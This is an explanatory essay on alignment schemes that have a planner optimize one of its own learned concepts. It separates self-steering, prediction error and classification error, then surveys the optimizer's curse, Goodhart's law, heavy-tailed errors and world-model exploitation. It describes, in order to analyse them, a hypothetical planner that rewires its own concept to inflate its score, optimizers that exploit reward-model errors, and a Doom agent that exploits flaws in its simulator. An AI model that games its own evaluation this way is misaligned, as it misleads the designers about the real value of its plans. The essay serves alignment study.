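# Three ways a planner can go wrong when it optimizes its own concept

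## A planner aimed at one of its own concepts

AI alignment is the problem of getting an AI system to pursue the goals its designers intend. Many approaches supply the goal from outside, through rewards, examples or written rules. A few researchers have proposed taking it from inside the system instead. An AI that has learned a lot about the world has presumably learned concepts such as "diamond" or "human flourishing". The designers would find the concept they want and have the system judge each plan by how strongly the plan's predicted result activates that concept. Such a system can still choose a bad plan for three different reasons, and a fix for one may not help with the others.

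### How the parts fit together

A plan is a course of action an agent could take, such as building a factory. The *world model* is the learned part of the agent that predicts what a plan would lead to. The *concept* is a learned internal representation (in a neural network, typically a pattern of activity) that responds more or less strongly to a predicted outcome. The *planner* searches for plans and picks one by its score. In the designs discussed here, the score is how strongly the concept responds to the plan's predicted outcome.

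Suppose an agent's planner uses the concept "diamond" to score plans. The planner proposes digging in an old riverbed. The world model predicts a heap of gravel with two small diamonds in it, and the concept responds weakly. The planner then proposes buying stock from a bankrupt jeweller. The world model predicts a tray of forty stones, and the concept responds much more strongly. The planner continues until it runs out of time, and then the agent acts on the plan that scored highest. Until the agent acts, the concept has responded only to predictions of diamonds, not to actual diamonds.

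A learned concept of diamond responds more or less strongly to a stone, depending on which features the system came to associate with diamonds. A definition, such as carbon atoms in a certain crystal lattice, would instead classify each stone as a diamond or not. The *intended target* is what the designers wanted the concept to pick out, and nothing in how the system works guarantees that the concept matches it.

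Writing down a definition might be feasible for diamonds, but it looks very hard for most things people care about. The alignment researcher John Wentworth argued in *Testing The Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* (2021) that this is because people care about trees, cars and other people, not directly about the low-level physical state of the world, and nobody knows how to translate those concepts into descriptions of that state. Using a concept that the AI has already learned would spare the designers that translation.

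### Would the AI have the right concept?

The *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the main reason for thinking so. It holds that the structure of the world leads very different minds to roughly the same concepts. Wentworth splits it into three claims. The first is that, for most physical systems, a short summary holds all the information that matters far away from the system. A gear contains an enormous number of atoms, but to predict the rest of the gearbox, all one needs to know about the gear is its angle of rotation. In a box of gas, chaotic collisions soon erase every detail of the molecules' starting positions, and only the energy, the number of molecules and the volume remain useful for prediction. The second claim is that these summaries are the concepts people use in everyday thought and language. The third is that a wide variety of other minds, including artificial ones, will learn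 approximately the same summaries. Wentworth presented this as a hypothesis to be tested, and said that the tools for testing it did not yet exist.

Some everyday evidence supports it. In *Natural Latents*, Wentworth and David Lorell (2025) note that babies can learn a word from a handful of examples, which would be impossible if they had not already mostly sorted the world into candidate meanings. They also point out that neural networks contain human-interpretable structure, and that engineers have successfully grafted parts of one network onto another. Their paper is mainly about mathematical conditions that guarantee a translation between two agents' concepts. In *Natural Abstractions* (2023), Erik Jenner, Leon Lang and Lawrence Chan wrote out proofs for several of the research programme's theoretical results, but criticized its progress, methods and relevance to alignment.

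More careful measurement has since weakened part of the evidence. In 2024 Huh and colleagues proposed the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, which says that neural networks' internal representations grow more alike as the networks get bigger, even when one network handles images and the other text. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, found that the usual measures of similarity rise with network size even for unrelated representations. Wider layers produce more similarity by chance, and deeper networks offer more pairs of layers to search for a best match. They estimated the chance level by shuffling how items were matched between the two networks, then corrected the scores for it.

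After the correction, most of the global convergence disappeared. The networks still tended to place the same items close together, though not at the same distances. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) finds the same pattern, even with a measure of distance that follows the local shape of the data. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) takes up the newer question of whether world models that predict the effects of actions also converge.

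This is somewhat encouraging for someone hoping to use an AI's concept. If an AI and a person agree about which things are most like a diamond, they will probably agree about ordinary diamonds. But these comparisons cover only a fixed set of samples, and a planner also considers outcomes outside that set.

### Retargeting the search

Wentworth (2022) gives the bluntest version of the proposal in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*. He had noticed that many complicated alignment schemes came with a remark that they would work better given great tools for interpretability, the study of what goes on inside trained networks. He argued that with tools that good, one could skip the complicated scheme and "just retarget the search".

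The proposal rests on two assumptions:

- Some version of the natural abstraction hypothesis is true, and the AI ends up with an internal concept for a suitable goal. Wentworth's candidates include human values, what the user intends, imitation of humans, and *corrigibility* (roughly, willingness to accept correction).
- Training produces a general-purpose search process inside the AI, one that can look for ways to reach many different goals depending on which goal it receives.

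The designers identify the search process and the concept that corresponds to the goal they want. They then rewire the search process, or set its input, so that it searches for ways to satisfy that concept.

The proposal is attractive because it removes what alignment researchers call the *inner alignment* problem, in which a system trained toward one goal may come to pursue another. The designers set the goal directly instead of relying on training to instil it. The *outer alignment* problem, choosing a goal that would be good to pursue, remains. Wentworth acknowledges this, and he values the proposal partly because it makes the remaining difficulty easy to see, while other schemes move it from one part of the design to another.

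He acknowledges other complications but regards them as details. There may be no ready-made concept to pick out, in which case the first step becomes more like writing a description of the goal in the AI's internal language. Some goals may be easier to express in that language than others; he guesses that "user intention" or "human mimicry" would be easier than "human values". The designers would probably have to retarget the search process repeatedly during training, while it was still half-formed, because otherwise the AI might become misaligned before they retargeted it.

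He worries more that the method does not seem robust enough for a superintelligence, since a very capable planner aimed at not quite the right target could be catastrophic. He would want a target that fails gracefully. The AI would also have to handle changes in its basic picture of the world, or the concept might stop working as the AI learned more. Finally, either of the two assumptions could be false. He replies that their failure would damage many rival schemes too, and that an AI without a general-purpose search process might not be very dangerous anyway.

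More than three years later, the plan was much the same. In *The Plan − 2025 Update*, from 31 December 2025, Wentworth still intended to understand agency and abstraction well enough to do reliable interpretability, then look through the AI's concepts for a good target, then retarget the search. Only the last step aims the planner, and it has to wait for a theory that does not yet exist. Wentworth called natural latents, the subject of his work with Lorell, a major foothold on the theory of abstraction, but said that the next foothold was still to be found and that finding it was now the main focus.

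Readers of the update raised two objections that bear on whether anyone could build such a planner. One commenter argued that concepts like "love" and "humor" depend on the particular architecture of the human mind, and so may not be natural for an AI even if the hypothesis holds for trees and gases. Another doubted that a mind has a slot for the goal, because values are spread messily throughout it. On this view, it is hard to see what small edit to the brain of a clever person alone on an island for fifty years would make them spend a good share of that time on one chosen problem in number theory. At some point they would ask themselves why they were doing this, and an edit that stopped them from asking such questions would probably also stop them from doing good mathematics.

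One reply was that people can ask themselves what they would do if they had quite different goals, and come up with plans not much worse than their usual ones. This suggests that planning ability is separable from goals, at least for short periods. The objector more or less accepted this for ten minutes of work but still doubted it for a lifetime. The disagreement seems to be about whether a search can keep a goal permanently, as the proposal requires, since it is easy to believe that one can take on goals temporarily.

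### The moon-lover

Steven Byrnes (2023) made a similar proposal that does not depend on finding a search process inside a trained network. His *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like [model-based RL] AGI* concerns a hypothetical future AI that learns roughly as a human brain does within a lifetime. It would use a form of model-based reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns both a world model and a *value function* that rates how good things are. Researchers would not have to search for the place to intervene, because it is part of the agent's design.

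Byrnes gives the example of a person who falls in love with the moon. Someone the person greatly admires says that the moon is the best thing there is, and the person is completely convinced. The person then gazes at the moon, collects moon-themed trading cards, volunteers for a lunar mission, and would fight hard against a supervillain who planned to blow the moon up. In Byrnes's account, one part of the brain (more or less the cortex) produces thoughts, and another (more or less the basal ganglia) gives each thought a positive or negative value. The admired person's remark has changed the second part, so thoughts that involve the moon now score very high.

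In Byrnes's simplified model, the value of a thought is roughly a weighted average of the values of its pieces. The thought of a moon poster on a wall gets its value partly from "moon", partly from "poster" and partly from "white circle on a black background". This is why the trading cards become attractive. The cards do nothing for the moon, which suggests that a thought can score well without bringing about more of the thing the concept stands for. Byrnes grants that it makes little sense to call the moon good or bad in itself. But people assign value to concepts anyway, and he thinks future AIs plausibly will too, because all practical reasoning has to stop at something that just seems good.

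The same procedure could be applied to an AI instead of a person, with "human flourishing" in place of the moon. An AI that has taken in a lot of human language will have learned that concept, since it has to understand what people mean by the words. The designers find the matching pattern of activity, perhaps by letting the AI watch videos and noting which neurons fire when somebody says the phrase. They use interpretability tools to check that they have the right pattern, and not the one for "a person saying the words *human flourishing*". Then they edit the value function so that this concept scores extremely high, and perhaps set everything else to zero. With everything else at zero, the AI would have to work out afresh each time that recharging its battery serves human flourishing. Byrnes therefore suggests letting useful intermediate steps regain some value of their own, but the AI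 might then come to care about those steps at the expense of the goal.

Byrnes says he does not know what the AI would do then. He describes the concept as a not very coherent bundle of associations, which may stop going together as the AI learns more or considers unfamiliar plans. The proposal gives the designers no control over what the AI would care about after that. He has no strong reason to think that the plan would work or that it would fail. He calls it "mediocre," and the hope is for a future much better than the present but well short of the best possible.

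### Diamonds and liemonds

The two proposals differ in how the designers get at the planner, but both end with a planner that ranks plans by the response of a learned concept. It is easier to see how that can go wrong with a simpler goal than human flourishing. Diamonds are a familiar test case, and people can agree on whether a stone is a diamond without arguing about whether the outcome is good. In *A shot at the diamond-alignment problem*, Alex Turner (2022) asked whether simple training methods could produce an AI that cares about diamonds while it is still stupid and keeps caring once it is smart. He thought he could tell a plausible story in which they do.

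Suppose, then, that a planner scores its plans with its own concept "diamond", and that the designers want real diamonds. Suppose also that the world contains a lookalike, the *liemond*. Liemonds are easy to make and are not diamonds, but the thought of a liemond activates the planner's "diamond" concept too. The planner can now go wrong in three ways:

- **Prediction error:** the world model forecasts a pile of diamonds from a plan that would not produce them.
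- **Classification error:** the world model correctly forecasts a pile of liemonds, and the concept counts them as diamonds.
- **Self-steering:** the planner raises the activation of its "diamond" concept by acting on itself, without predicting any more diamonds.

Either of the first two failures could produce a warehouse full of liemonds. Examining the stones would not show which one occurred, because the two differ in what the world model predicted before the agent acted.

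Writers on these proposals have mostly distinguished two of these errors at a time, and neither Byrnes nor Wentworth sets out all three. Byrnes separates the second from the third. He thinks the AI would not modify itself to believe, falsely, that flourishing is everywhere, because it would judge that plan by its present values, and the plan would score badly. He treats whether the concept fits the right things in the first place as a separate question, and concedes that this problem may be real. For example, an AI devoted to "human flourishing" might try to stop people from becoming something superficially unlike humans. His list has no separate entry for ordinary wrong forecasts. Wentworth's post is mostly about a target that is slightly off, or that breaks down as the AI's picture of the world changes, and it does not discuss a planner that acts on its own activations.

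## Telling the three errors apart with one formula

To find out which error filled the warehouse with liemonds, one can compare the score the planner acted on with a few other scores for the same plan. For a plan p:

- T(p) is the real outcome, meaning what happens if the agent carries out the plan.
- M(p) is the outcome that the world model predicts.
- C(x) is the score that the concept, as it is now, gives to an outcome x.
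- D(x) is the score that the intended target gives to x.
- S(p) is the score the planner acts on when it compares p with other plans.

The designers care about D(T(p)), the worth of the real outcome by their standard, but the planner goes by S(p). The difference is the amount by which the planner overrates the plan, and it splits into three parts:

S(p) − D(T(p)) = [S(p) − C(M(p))] + [C(M(p)) − C(T(p))] + [C(T(p)) − D(T(p))]

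The bracket S(p) − C(M(p)) is self-steering, the part of the score that the present concept would not give to the predicted outcome. The bracket C(M(p)) − C(T(p)) is prediction error, because it applies the same concept to the predicted outcome and the actual outcome. The bracket C(T(p)) − D(T(p)) is classification error, because it applies two different standards to the actual outcome.

This formula is an identity that follows from the definitions, not a published theorem. Its right-hand side adds and subtracts C(M(p)) and C(T(p)), so it holds for any plan and any numbers. It only ensures that no part of the gap is left out or counted twice, and can't be used to work out how large the errors are.

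Under *current-concept evaluation*, the planner scores a plan's predicted outcome with its current concept, so S(p) equals C(M(p)) and the self-steering term is zero. The term becomes positive if the planner instead uses the concept as it would be after the plan, or if the agent raises the activation while planning.

The formula also needs C and D on a common scale. A concept's activation has no natural unit, so someone has to calibrate them before subtracting D from C, for example by counting the response to one ordinary diamond as one point. Without that step, the classification term would mostly reflect the choice of scale.

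### Four plans for getting diamonds

Suppose D gives one point for each real diamond. C does the same, but also gives one point for each liemond. The planner considers four plans:

- Buy the bankrupt jeweller's stock. The world model predicts forty diamonds, and forty arrive.
- Squeeze graphite in a workshop press. The world model has the chemistry wrong and predicts 100 diamonds. The real outcome is a flat lump of graphite.
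- Build a liemond factory. The world model predicts 200 liemonds, and the factory makes 200 liemonds.
- Rewire the concept so that it fires at 1,000 whatever is in front of it. The world model correctly predicts no stones at all, but the planner scores the plan with the rewired concept.

| Plan | S(p) | C(M(p)) | C(T(p)) | D(T(p)) | Self-steering | Prediction error | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
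| Buy stock | 40 | 40 | 40 | 40 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Press graphite | 100 | 100 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 100 | 0 |
| Make liemonds | 200 | 200 | 200 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 200 |
| Rewire concept | 1,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1,000 | 0 | 0 |

The planner chooses to rewire the concept. Suppose the designers notice this and make it score every plan with the present concept. The rewiring plan's score drops to 0, and the planner builds the liemond factory. The designers then correct the concept so that it distinguishes liemonds from diamonds, and the planner buys a press. It goes to the jeweller only after they also correct the chemistry.

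With any two of the three repairs, the planner would still produce a worthless plan. Someone who judged the repairs by counting diamonds would see no benefit from the first two repairs made and might wrongly conclude that they had failed.

A plan can contain several errors at once, and they can cancel. Suppose the world model predicts fifty clear diamonds from an old mine, but the mine yields fifty brown ones, and the concept counts only thirty of those as diamonds. The prediction error is 50 − 30 = 20, and the classification error is 30 − 50 = −20. The two cancel, so the planner's score of 50 is right by luck. A planner with an accurate score may therefore still have a faulty world model and a faulty concept.

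### Testing for each error

Each bracket compares two scores that differ in one ingredient. Swapping that ingredient gives a test for the matching error:

- **Hold the concept fixed.** Save a copy of the concept before the agent starts planning, and use the copy to score the predicted outcome. Any drop from S(p) is self-steering.
- **Replace the world model with the truth.** Carry out the plan, or run it in a simulator that the designers trust, and let the saved copy score the result. Any further drop is prediction error.
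- **Replace the concept with the intended target.** Have the designers score the real outcome themselves. The remaining drop is classification error.

For the warehouse, this means showing the stones to the saved copy of the concept. If the copy responds weakly and there was no self-steering, the planner must have wrongly forecast something else. If the copy responds strongly, the concept counts liemonds as diamonds.

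The tests are often hard to run. They can require carrying out a dangerous plan to see how it turns out, and for a target like "human flourishing" the designers may not know their own D well enough to score an unfamiliar outcome. Many experiments on these errors use small artificial worlds to avoid both problems.

A strong response from the saved copy does not prove that the forecast was right, though. Suppose the world model predicts 200 real diamonds, the plan delivers 200 liemonds, and the concept cannot tell the difference. Then C(M(p)) and C(T(p)) are both 200, D(T(p)) is 0, and the formula puts the whole gap under classification error. But the designers could have replaced the concept first and the world model afterwards. That order gives a different split:

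S(p) − D(T(p)) = [S(p) − C(M(p))] + [C(M(p)) − D(M(p))] + [D(M(p)) − D(T(p))]

The predicted stones are real diamonds, so D(M(p)) is 200. Replacing the concept now changes nothing, and the whole gap of 200 counts as prediction error. The arithmetic is correct both times. Neither repair alone would lower the plan's score, so the formula attributes the gap to whichever part the designers correct last.

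The opposite happens if the world model predicts 200 liemonds and the factory produces nothing. Either a better world model or a better concept would be enough to bring the score down to 0, so the formula attributes the error to whichever part the designers correct first.

The two orders agree when the concept is wrong by the same amount about the predicted outcome and the real one, as it is for all four plans in the table. When the amounts differ, the split depends on the order, and it is more useful to ask which repairs would have changed the planner's choice.

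### Why the winning plan is usually overrated

A planner may compare millions of plans, and it is more likely to choose those whose value it greatly overestimates. In decision analysis, *The Optimizer's Curse* (Smith and Winkler, 2006) showed that when people rank options by estimated value, the one they choose tends to disappoint even if every estimate is unbiased, meaning correct on average.

In the simplest example, three options are all worth zero, and the estimate of each has a normally distributed error with a standard deviation of 1. The highest of the three estimates averages 0.85, so someone who picks that option expects 0.85 on average and gets zero. The average disappointment rises to 1.03 with four options and 1.54 with ten.

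*Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse* (Ben-Haim, 2019) gives a short general proof. The winner is the option with the highest estimate, and the best option is the one with the highest true value. The winner's estimate is at least as high as the best option's, and the winner's true value is no higher than the best option's. So the winner's overestimate is at least as large as the best option's, which averages zero because the estimates are unbiased. The winner's overestimate therefore averages zero or more.

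The curse is weaker when the options' true values differ. If the three options are worth −1, 0 and 1, the average disappointment falls to 0.54, and the decision maker picks the best option 73% of the time. If they are worth −3, 0 and 3, the average disappointment falls to 0.07. These figures come from *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007). The original article gave 0.22 for the first case because of a simulation error, so the curse fades more slowly than it reported.

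Shared errors also weaken the effect. Take two equally good options, each with an estimate that is equally likely to be too high or too low by a fixed amount. If the errors are independent, there is a 75% chance that at least one estimate is too high, and the decision maker will pick that one. If both estimates always have the same error, the chance is 50%, and the winning estimate is correct on average. A concept that overrates every plan by the same amount therefore doesn't affect which plan the planner chooses, while errors that differ from plan to plan can lead it to choose a worse one.

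### How the errors share a high score

If real value and the errors are normally distributed, one can calculate how much each error contributes to a high score. Suppose the planner uses current-concept evaluation, so there is no self-steering. Across the plans it considers, real value has a variance of 4, while prediction error and classification error each have a variance of 1. All three are independent and have an average of zero. The score is their sum, so its variance is 6.

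Each component's expected share of any given score then equals its share of the variance. A plan that scores 12 has, on average, a real value of 12 × 4/6 = 8, a prediction error of 2 and a classification error of 2.

To see why, write v for the value and x and y for the two errors. The smaller v²/4 + x² + y² is, the more likely the combination. Among combinations with v + x + y = 12, this sum is smallest when v/4 = x = y, which gives v = 8 and x = y = 2. For normal distributions, the most likely combination is also the average one. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (Gao, Schulman and Hilton, 2022) proves the version with a single error term.

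About one plan in two million would score as high as 12 here. Improving the planner can lower the winning score. Suppose the designers eliminate prediction error by perfecting the world model, and the planner searches the same number of plans. The scores vary less, so the winning score falls to about 11, but the winner's real value rises from 8 to about 8.8.

Smith and Winkler propose discounting high estimates by combining them with a prior expectation of how good such options usually are. In the example, this means multiplying every score by two-thirds. The planner would then expect 8 from the winning plan and, on average, get 8. But if all the scores are equally noisy, the discount leaves their order unchanged and the planner makes the same choice. It changes the choice only if the planner knows which plans have noisier scores. Ben-Haim objects that the remedy needs probability distributions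 that a decision maker may be unable to obtain.

The curse is one form of *Goodhart's law*, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once people make it a target. Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four types:

- *Regressional*: selecting for an imperfect measure also selects for its noise, as in the examples above.
- *Extremal*: selection leads to unusual cases in which the measure and the goal no longer go together.
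- *Causal*: someone acts on the measure in a way that breaks its link with the goal, for example a teacher who changes the grades.
- *Adversarial*: another agent with different goals exploits the measure.

These types describe how a measure fails, while the three errors describe which part of the planner fails, so the two schemes overlap. For example, a world model or a concept can fail in a regressional or an extremal way. Self-steering most resembles the teacher changing the grades. *Embedded Agency* (Demski and Garrabrant, 2019) describes the regressional type as the easiest to beat ("just use Bayes!") and the extremal type as more worrying, because behaviour can change sharply with little warning.

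In the normal example, two-thirds of every extra point of score is real value, so a longer search always helps. Gao and colleagues point out that their own results do not fit this example. They worked with *reward models*, networks that score a language model's answers. As they optimized harder, real quality first rose and then declined, which *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) also recounts. Either the errors had a different distribution or something other than regressional error was involved.

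### Errors with heavy tails

Extreme values are very rare in a normal distribution. In a *heavy-tailed* distribution, such as that of financial returns, the chance of an extreme value falls more slowly than any exponential as the value grows. When the sum of two heavy-tailed quantities is very large, it is usually because one of them is enormous, not because both are fairly large.

This changes what a very high score means. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, considered a score made of real value plus error, and asked how valuable the options above a threshold are as the threshold rises. They proved that the expected value falls back to the average over all options if three conditions hold:

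- The error is independent of the value.
- The error is *subexponential*, which is slightly stronger than heavy-tailed. It means that when two such errors add up to something huge, nearly always just one of them is huge.
- The value has a finite average, and its tail is sufficiently lighter than the tail of the error.

In the limit, picking a plan with a very high score is then no better than picking one at random, because almost all of the rise in score is error. But Kwa and colleagues also proved that if the error is independent and its tail is lighter than any exponential, and if value has no upper limit, then the expected value rises without limit as the score threshold rises.

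*Whether or Where?* (Gui, Shao and colleagues, 2026) explains where the dividing line lies when value has a maximum. A high score could come from a good plan with some error, or from a poor plan with slightly more error. The dividing line depends on how much less likely the larger error is. The table shows how many times more likely a plan worth 1 is to reach a given score than a plan worth 0. The normal errors have a standard deviation of 1. The Laplace distribution has exponential tails on both sides and a scale of 1. Student's t distribution has heavy tails and, here, three degrees of freedom.

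| Distribution of the error | At a score of 20 | At a score of 100 | Expected value under ever stronger selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 300 million | about 10⁴³ | Approaches the maximum |
| Laplace | 2.7 | 2.7 | Levels off between average and maximum |
| Student's t | 1.23 | 1.04 | Returns to the average |

With normal errors, the higher a plan's score, the stronger the evidence that the plan is good. With Laplace errors, the evidence eventually stops getting stronger as the score rises. With heavy-tailed errors, it eventually weakens toward nothing, because an error of 100 is almost as likely as an error of 99.

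When errors are heavy-tailed, a moderate search can increase the real value of the choice before a longer search undoes the gain. Gui and colleagues simulated *best-of-N selection*, in which a system generates N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. When the errors followed a t-distribution with 2.5 to 6 degrees of freedom, real value peaked and began to fall before N reached 512. With 30 degrees of freedom, it was still rising at 512, although the theory implies that it eventually returns to the average in that case too. A successful test with a few hundred candidates is therefore weak evidence that a search through millions will succeed.

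Heavy tails also break the rule that each error contributes to a high score in proportion to its variance. In the example with variances of 4, 1 and 1, classification error might instead be zero for almost every plan, with the concept giving 100 undeserved points to the one plan in a million that involves something like a liemond. The variance of classification error would then be only about 0.01, or 0.2% of the total. A search through ten thousand plans would probably find no such plan, but a search through ten million would find about ten and choose one, and nearly all of the winning score would be classification error. This error is bounded, so its tail isn't strictly heavy, but it affects the planner in the same way. Designers who worked on the error with the largest variance would be improving the world model instead of reducing classification error.

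### What happens without independence

Independence is a strong assumption because it requires errors to be no more common among bad plans than among good ones, and there is little reason to expect that. For example, a liemond factory scores well because it makes something other than diamonds.

Even normal errors can ruin the choice of plan if they are not independent of value. Kwa and colleagues give an example in which value follows a standard normal distribution. Plans worth between −1 and 1 have normal errors with a variance of 4, and all other plans have no error. A score of 20 could then come from a plan worth 20, which is twenty standard deviations from the average. It could also come from a plan worth about 1 with an error of about 19, which is only nine and a half standard deviations out and vastly more likely. As the score grows, the expected value approaches 1, not 0 as Kwa and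 colleagues state, because the noisy plans with the highest value need the least error to reach a given score. They are still right that selecting for a high score does not find the better plans, even though there is no limit to how good a plan can be.

Selection can also do harm. If the errors are normally distributed but spread most widely among the worst plans, the highest scores eventually come from those plans. In Gui and colleagues' simulations of this case, selection ended up doing worse than a random choice. In one of the failing cases, the score still ranked candidates with an accuracy of 0.83, so an ordinary accuracy test might not have revealed the problem.

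*Tail Competition Explains Scaling in Best-of-N Sampling for Verifiable Problems* (2026) includes a formula for roughly when this kind of turn comes. It concerns answers that are either right or wrong, with normally distributed scores in each group. Suppose right answers score higher on average but wrong answers have more widely spread scores. The best wrong answer catches up with the best right answer at about

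n* = exp( (μ_c − μ_w)² / (2(σ_w − σ_c)²) )

candidates, where μ is the average score, σ is the standard deviation, and c and w stand for correct and wrong. With standard deviations of 1 for right answers and 1.5 for wrong ones, a lead of 2 points on average lasts until about 3,000 candidates. A lead of 1 point lasts until about 7. For a planner one can read "diamonds" for right answers and "liemonds" for wrong ones.

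Dependence does not always have such a large effect. *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) studies a goal and an error that are jointly normal with covariance c. If the goal has variance a and the error has variance b, each extra point of score brings an average of (a + c)/(a + b + 2c) points of the goal. This average is positive whenever the goal varies more than the error. In the example above, a is 4 and b is 2, so a covariance of 1 lowers the average from 0.67 to 0.63, and a covariance of −1 raises it to 0.75. The average can turn negative if the error varies more than the goal and tends to be large where the goal is low. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, each extra point of score lowers the goal by a quarter of a point on average.

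They also constructed a heavy-tailed case in which low values of the goal tend to come with large errors, and selection drives the goal down to its minimum. Within this family of examples, the goal declines faster when the error's tail is lighter, the reverse of what one would expect from the independent case. The weight of the tail alone therefore does not determine how bad the result will be.

*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) distinguishes a *weak* Goodhart's law, in which further optimization is useless, from a *strong* one, in which it is harmful. It also estimates how selective one can safely be when the error has a thick tail. If the measure and the goal have a correlation of 0.9, one should not select more narrowly than roughly the top half of the options. Selecting the top 1% would require a correlation of 0.99995. In the normal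 example above, the correlation between score and value was only 0.82, yet picking one plan in two million still worked well. A correlation measured over ordinary plans is therefore a poor guide to how selective one can be, unless one also knows something about the tails.

### Are real errors heavy-tailed?

The direct evidence comes from reward models and is fairly reassuring. Kwa and colleagues found that the score distributions of two open reward models were mostly consistent with light tails, though one set of random inputs gave an ambiguous result. They also searched for text that would get an extreme score from one of the models, but the gains were small. They inferred that the errors are probably light-tailed too, but unlikely to be independent of quality. They think this dependence probably explains why Gao and colleagues still saw real quality decline.

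Gui and colleagues tested 13 reward models on five tasks with answers that a computer could check. In 59 of the 65 combinations, the top-scoring eighth of answers were no worse than average. All six exceptions were in code generation. In one of them, accuracy peaked when the system chose between two candidates and was about 6 percentage points lower when it chose among 32. In three others, choosing by score was harmful even with two candidates. These failures were rare, but the test stopped at 32 candidates.

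Both studies concern networks that score finished text. A planner that forecasts a long sequence of events may make errors with heavier tails. For instance, if each step multiplies the forecast error by a random factor, the total error will be roughly log-normal, which is heavy-tailed. This is only a theoretical reason to suspect heavy tails in prediction error.

Real value may have a heavy tail as well. A plan that leads to a cheap way to make diamonds could be worth thousands of times more than a visit to the jeweller. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025), which reviews the theoretical results, notes that optimization remains useful when real value has a heavier tail than the error. The result that selection becomes worthless applies only when the error has the heavier tail.

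It also needs scores that can keep rising. A network with a limited input has only finitely many possible scores, so strictly speaking its errors have no heavy tail. In practice, it matters only whether they look heavy-tailed over the range a search can reach. Kwa and colleagues note that capping the reward prevents the catastrophic case, but can cause trouble where the real stakes have no such limit. A stock-trading system with capped rewards would have no incentive to prefer a large loss to a ruinous one.

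The selection method also matters. Kwa and colleagues showed that, with heavy-tailed rewards, a training process can reach an arbitrarily high average score while hardly changing the model's behaviour, by producing an extreme output on rare occasions. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) finds that best-of-N selection avoids the severe form of this problem for a class of distributions that includes some heavy tails but excludes power laws. For these distributions, the score can grow only about as fast as a power of the logarithm of N, but the real value can still return to the average.

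These results describe selection from a random sample of plans. The number of candidates determines how far into the tail the search reaches, and the planner finds large errors only by chance. A planner that builds a plan step by step, keeping each change that raises the score, could reach the same errors after far fewer attempts.

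## When the world model predicts the wrong outcome

A world model is trained on records of what happened when an agent acted, until it closely predicts each recorded next state. It therefore forecasts well for the kinds of action in the records, but training doesn't ensure that it is accurate for other kinds. The planner chooses actions only by their score, regardless of whether the model forecasts their outcomes well.

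In *gradient-based planning*, the planner leaves that familiar region by small steps:

- It starts with a random sequence of actions, and the world model forecasts the outcome.
- It calculates how a slight change in each action would change the score.
- It changes every action a little in the direction that raises the score, gets a new forecast, and repeats this many times.

A change to the plan can raise the score because the real outcome would be better, or because the forecast has become more wrong in the plan's favour. In the notation used above, C(M(p)) = C(T(p)) + e(p), where e(p) is the prediction error. The planner follows the gradient of this sum, so it cannot tell the two causes apart. Once the plan is about as good as it can get, further gains in the score come mostly from the error.

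Liu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *CriticJEPA*, measured this with a simulated four-legged robot in a maze. They stopped the planner after 0, 10, 30 and 90 improvement steps, executed the plans from the same saved states, and compared the results with the model's predictions. The robot's real distance from the goal, measured in the model's learned features, fell from 25.3 to 23.0 over the first 10 improvement steps, then hardly changed and was 23.4 after 90. The predicted distance kept falling, and the gap between the two nearly doubled, from 8.6 to 16.7.

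The same world model was fairly good at comparing plans that had not been optimized against it. It picked the best of eight recorded action sequences 27% of the time, against 12.5% for a random choice, but it picked the best of eight plans from long gradient searches only 12% of the time. A planner that samples many plans and keeps the one the model rates highest also ends up with overrated plans, because of the optimizer's curse.

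### How errors grow over a long forecast

To forecast a long plan, the world model has to start each prediction from its own previous prediction. Suppose every step adds a new error of size e and multiplies the errors already present by L. After H steps the total is

e(1 + L + … + L^(H−1)) = e(L^H − 1)/(L − 1).

With e = 1 millimetre and L = 1.2, the forecast is off by 26 millimetres after ten steps and 187 after twenty. If L is below 1, as for a ball rolling to the bottom of a bowl, the total error levels off. In practice, e may grow as the forecast drifts into states that the records cover poorly.

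*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) turns this into a limit on how far ahead it is safe to plan. It calls a world model exploitable if the model ranks one policy (a rule for choosing actions) above another that is actually better. If the set of policies is rich enough, nearly every imperfect model is exploitable. The exceptions are models that rank all the policies correctly and cases where all policies are equally good.

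Small reversals may not matter, so the paper also asks when a reversal can be larger than some tolerance ε. Let each step's reward lie between 0 and 1, and let δ be the most by which the model misjudges the probability of any event at the next step. No reversal larger than ε is possible as long as the planning horizon is at most

H(ε, δ) = [ (1 + ε) + √( (1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ ) ] / 2.

If ε = 1, the largest reward possible in a single step, a model with δ = 0.01 is safe for 11 steps and one with δ = 0.0001 is safe for 101. Making the model a hundred times more accurate therefore extends the safe horizon only about ninefold. This is a worst case, and an actual model may do much better.

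### An agent trained inside a learned game

In the best-known example, *World Models*, Ha and Schmidhuber (2018) trained an agent to play part of the video game Doom without letting it practise in the game. Monsters across a room throw fireballs, and the score is the number of time steps the agent survives, up to 2,100. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games of random play and trained networks to predict the next frame and whether the agent would die. They then trained a small controller entirely inside the predicted game and tested it in the real one.

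In early runs, the agent found a way of moving that stopped the world model's monsters from firing. When a fireball began to form, the agent could make it vanish by moving a certain way. Neither trick works in the real game. Ha and Schmidhuber thought they had made such tricks easier to find by giving the controller access to the predictor's internal state.

They could adjust how random the predictions were with a setting called the temperature. The results were:

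| Temperature | Average score in the learned game | Average score in the real game |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scored 210 in the real game. Survival time is scored the same way in both games, so there is no classification error, and the whole 1,893-step gap in the first row is prediction error.

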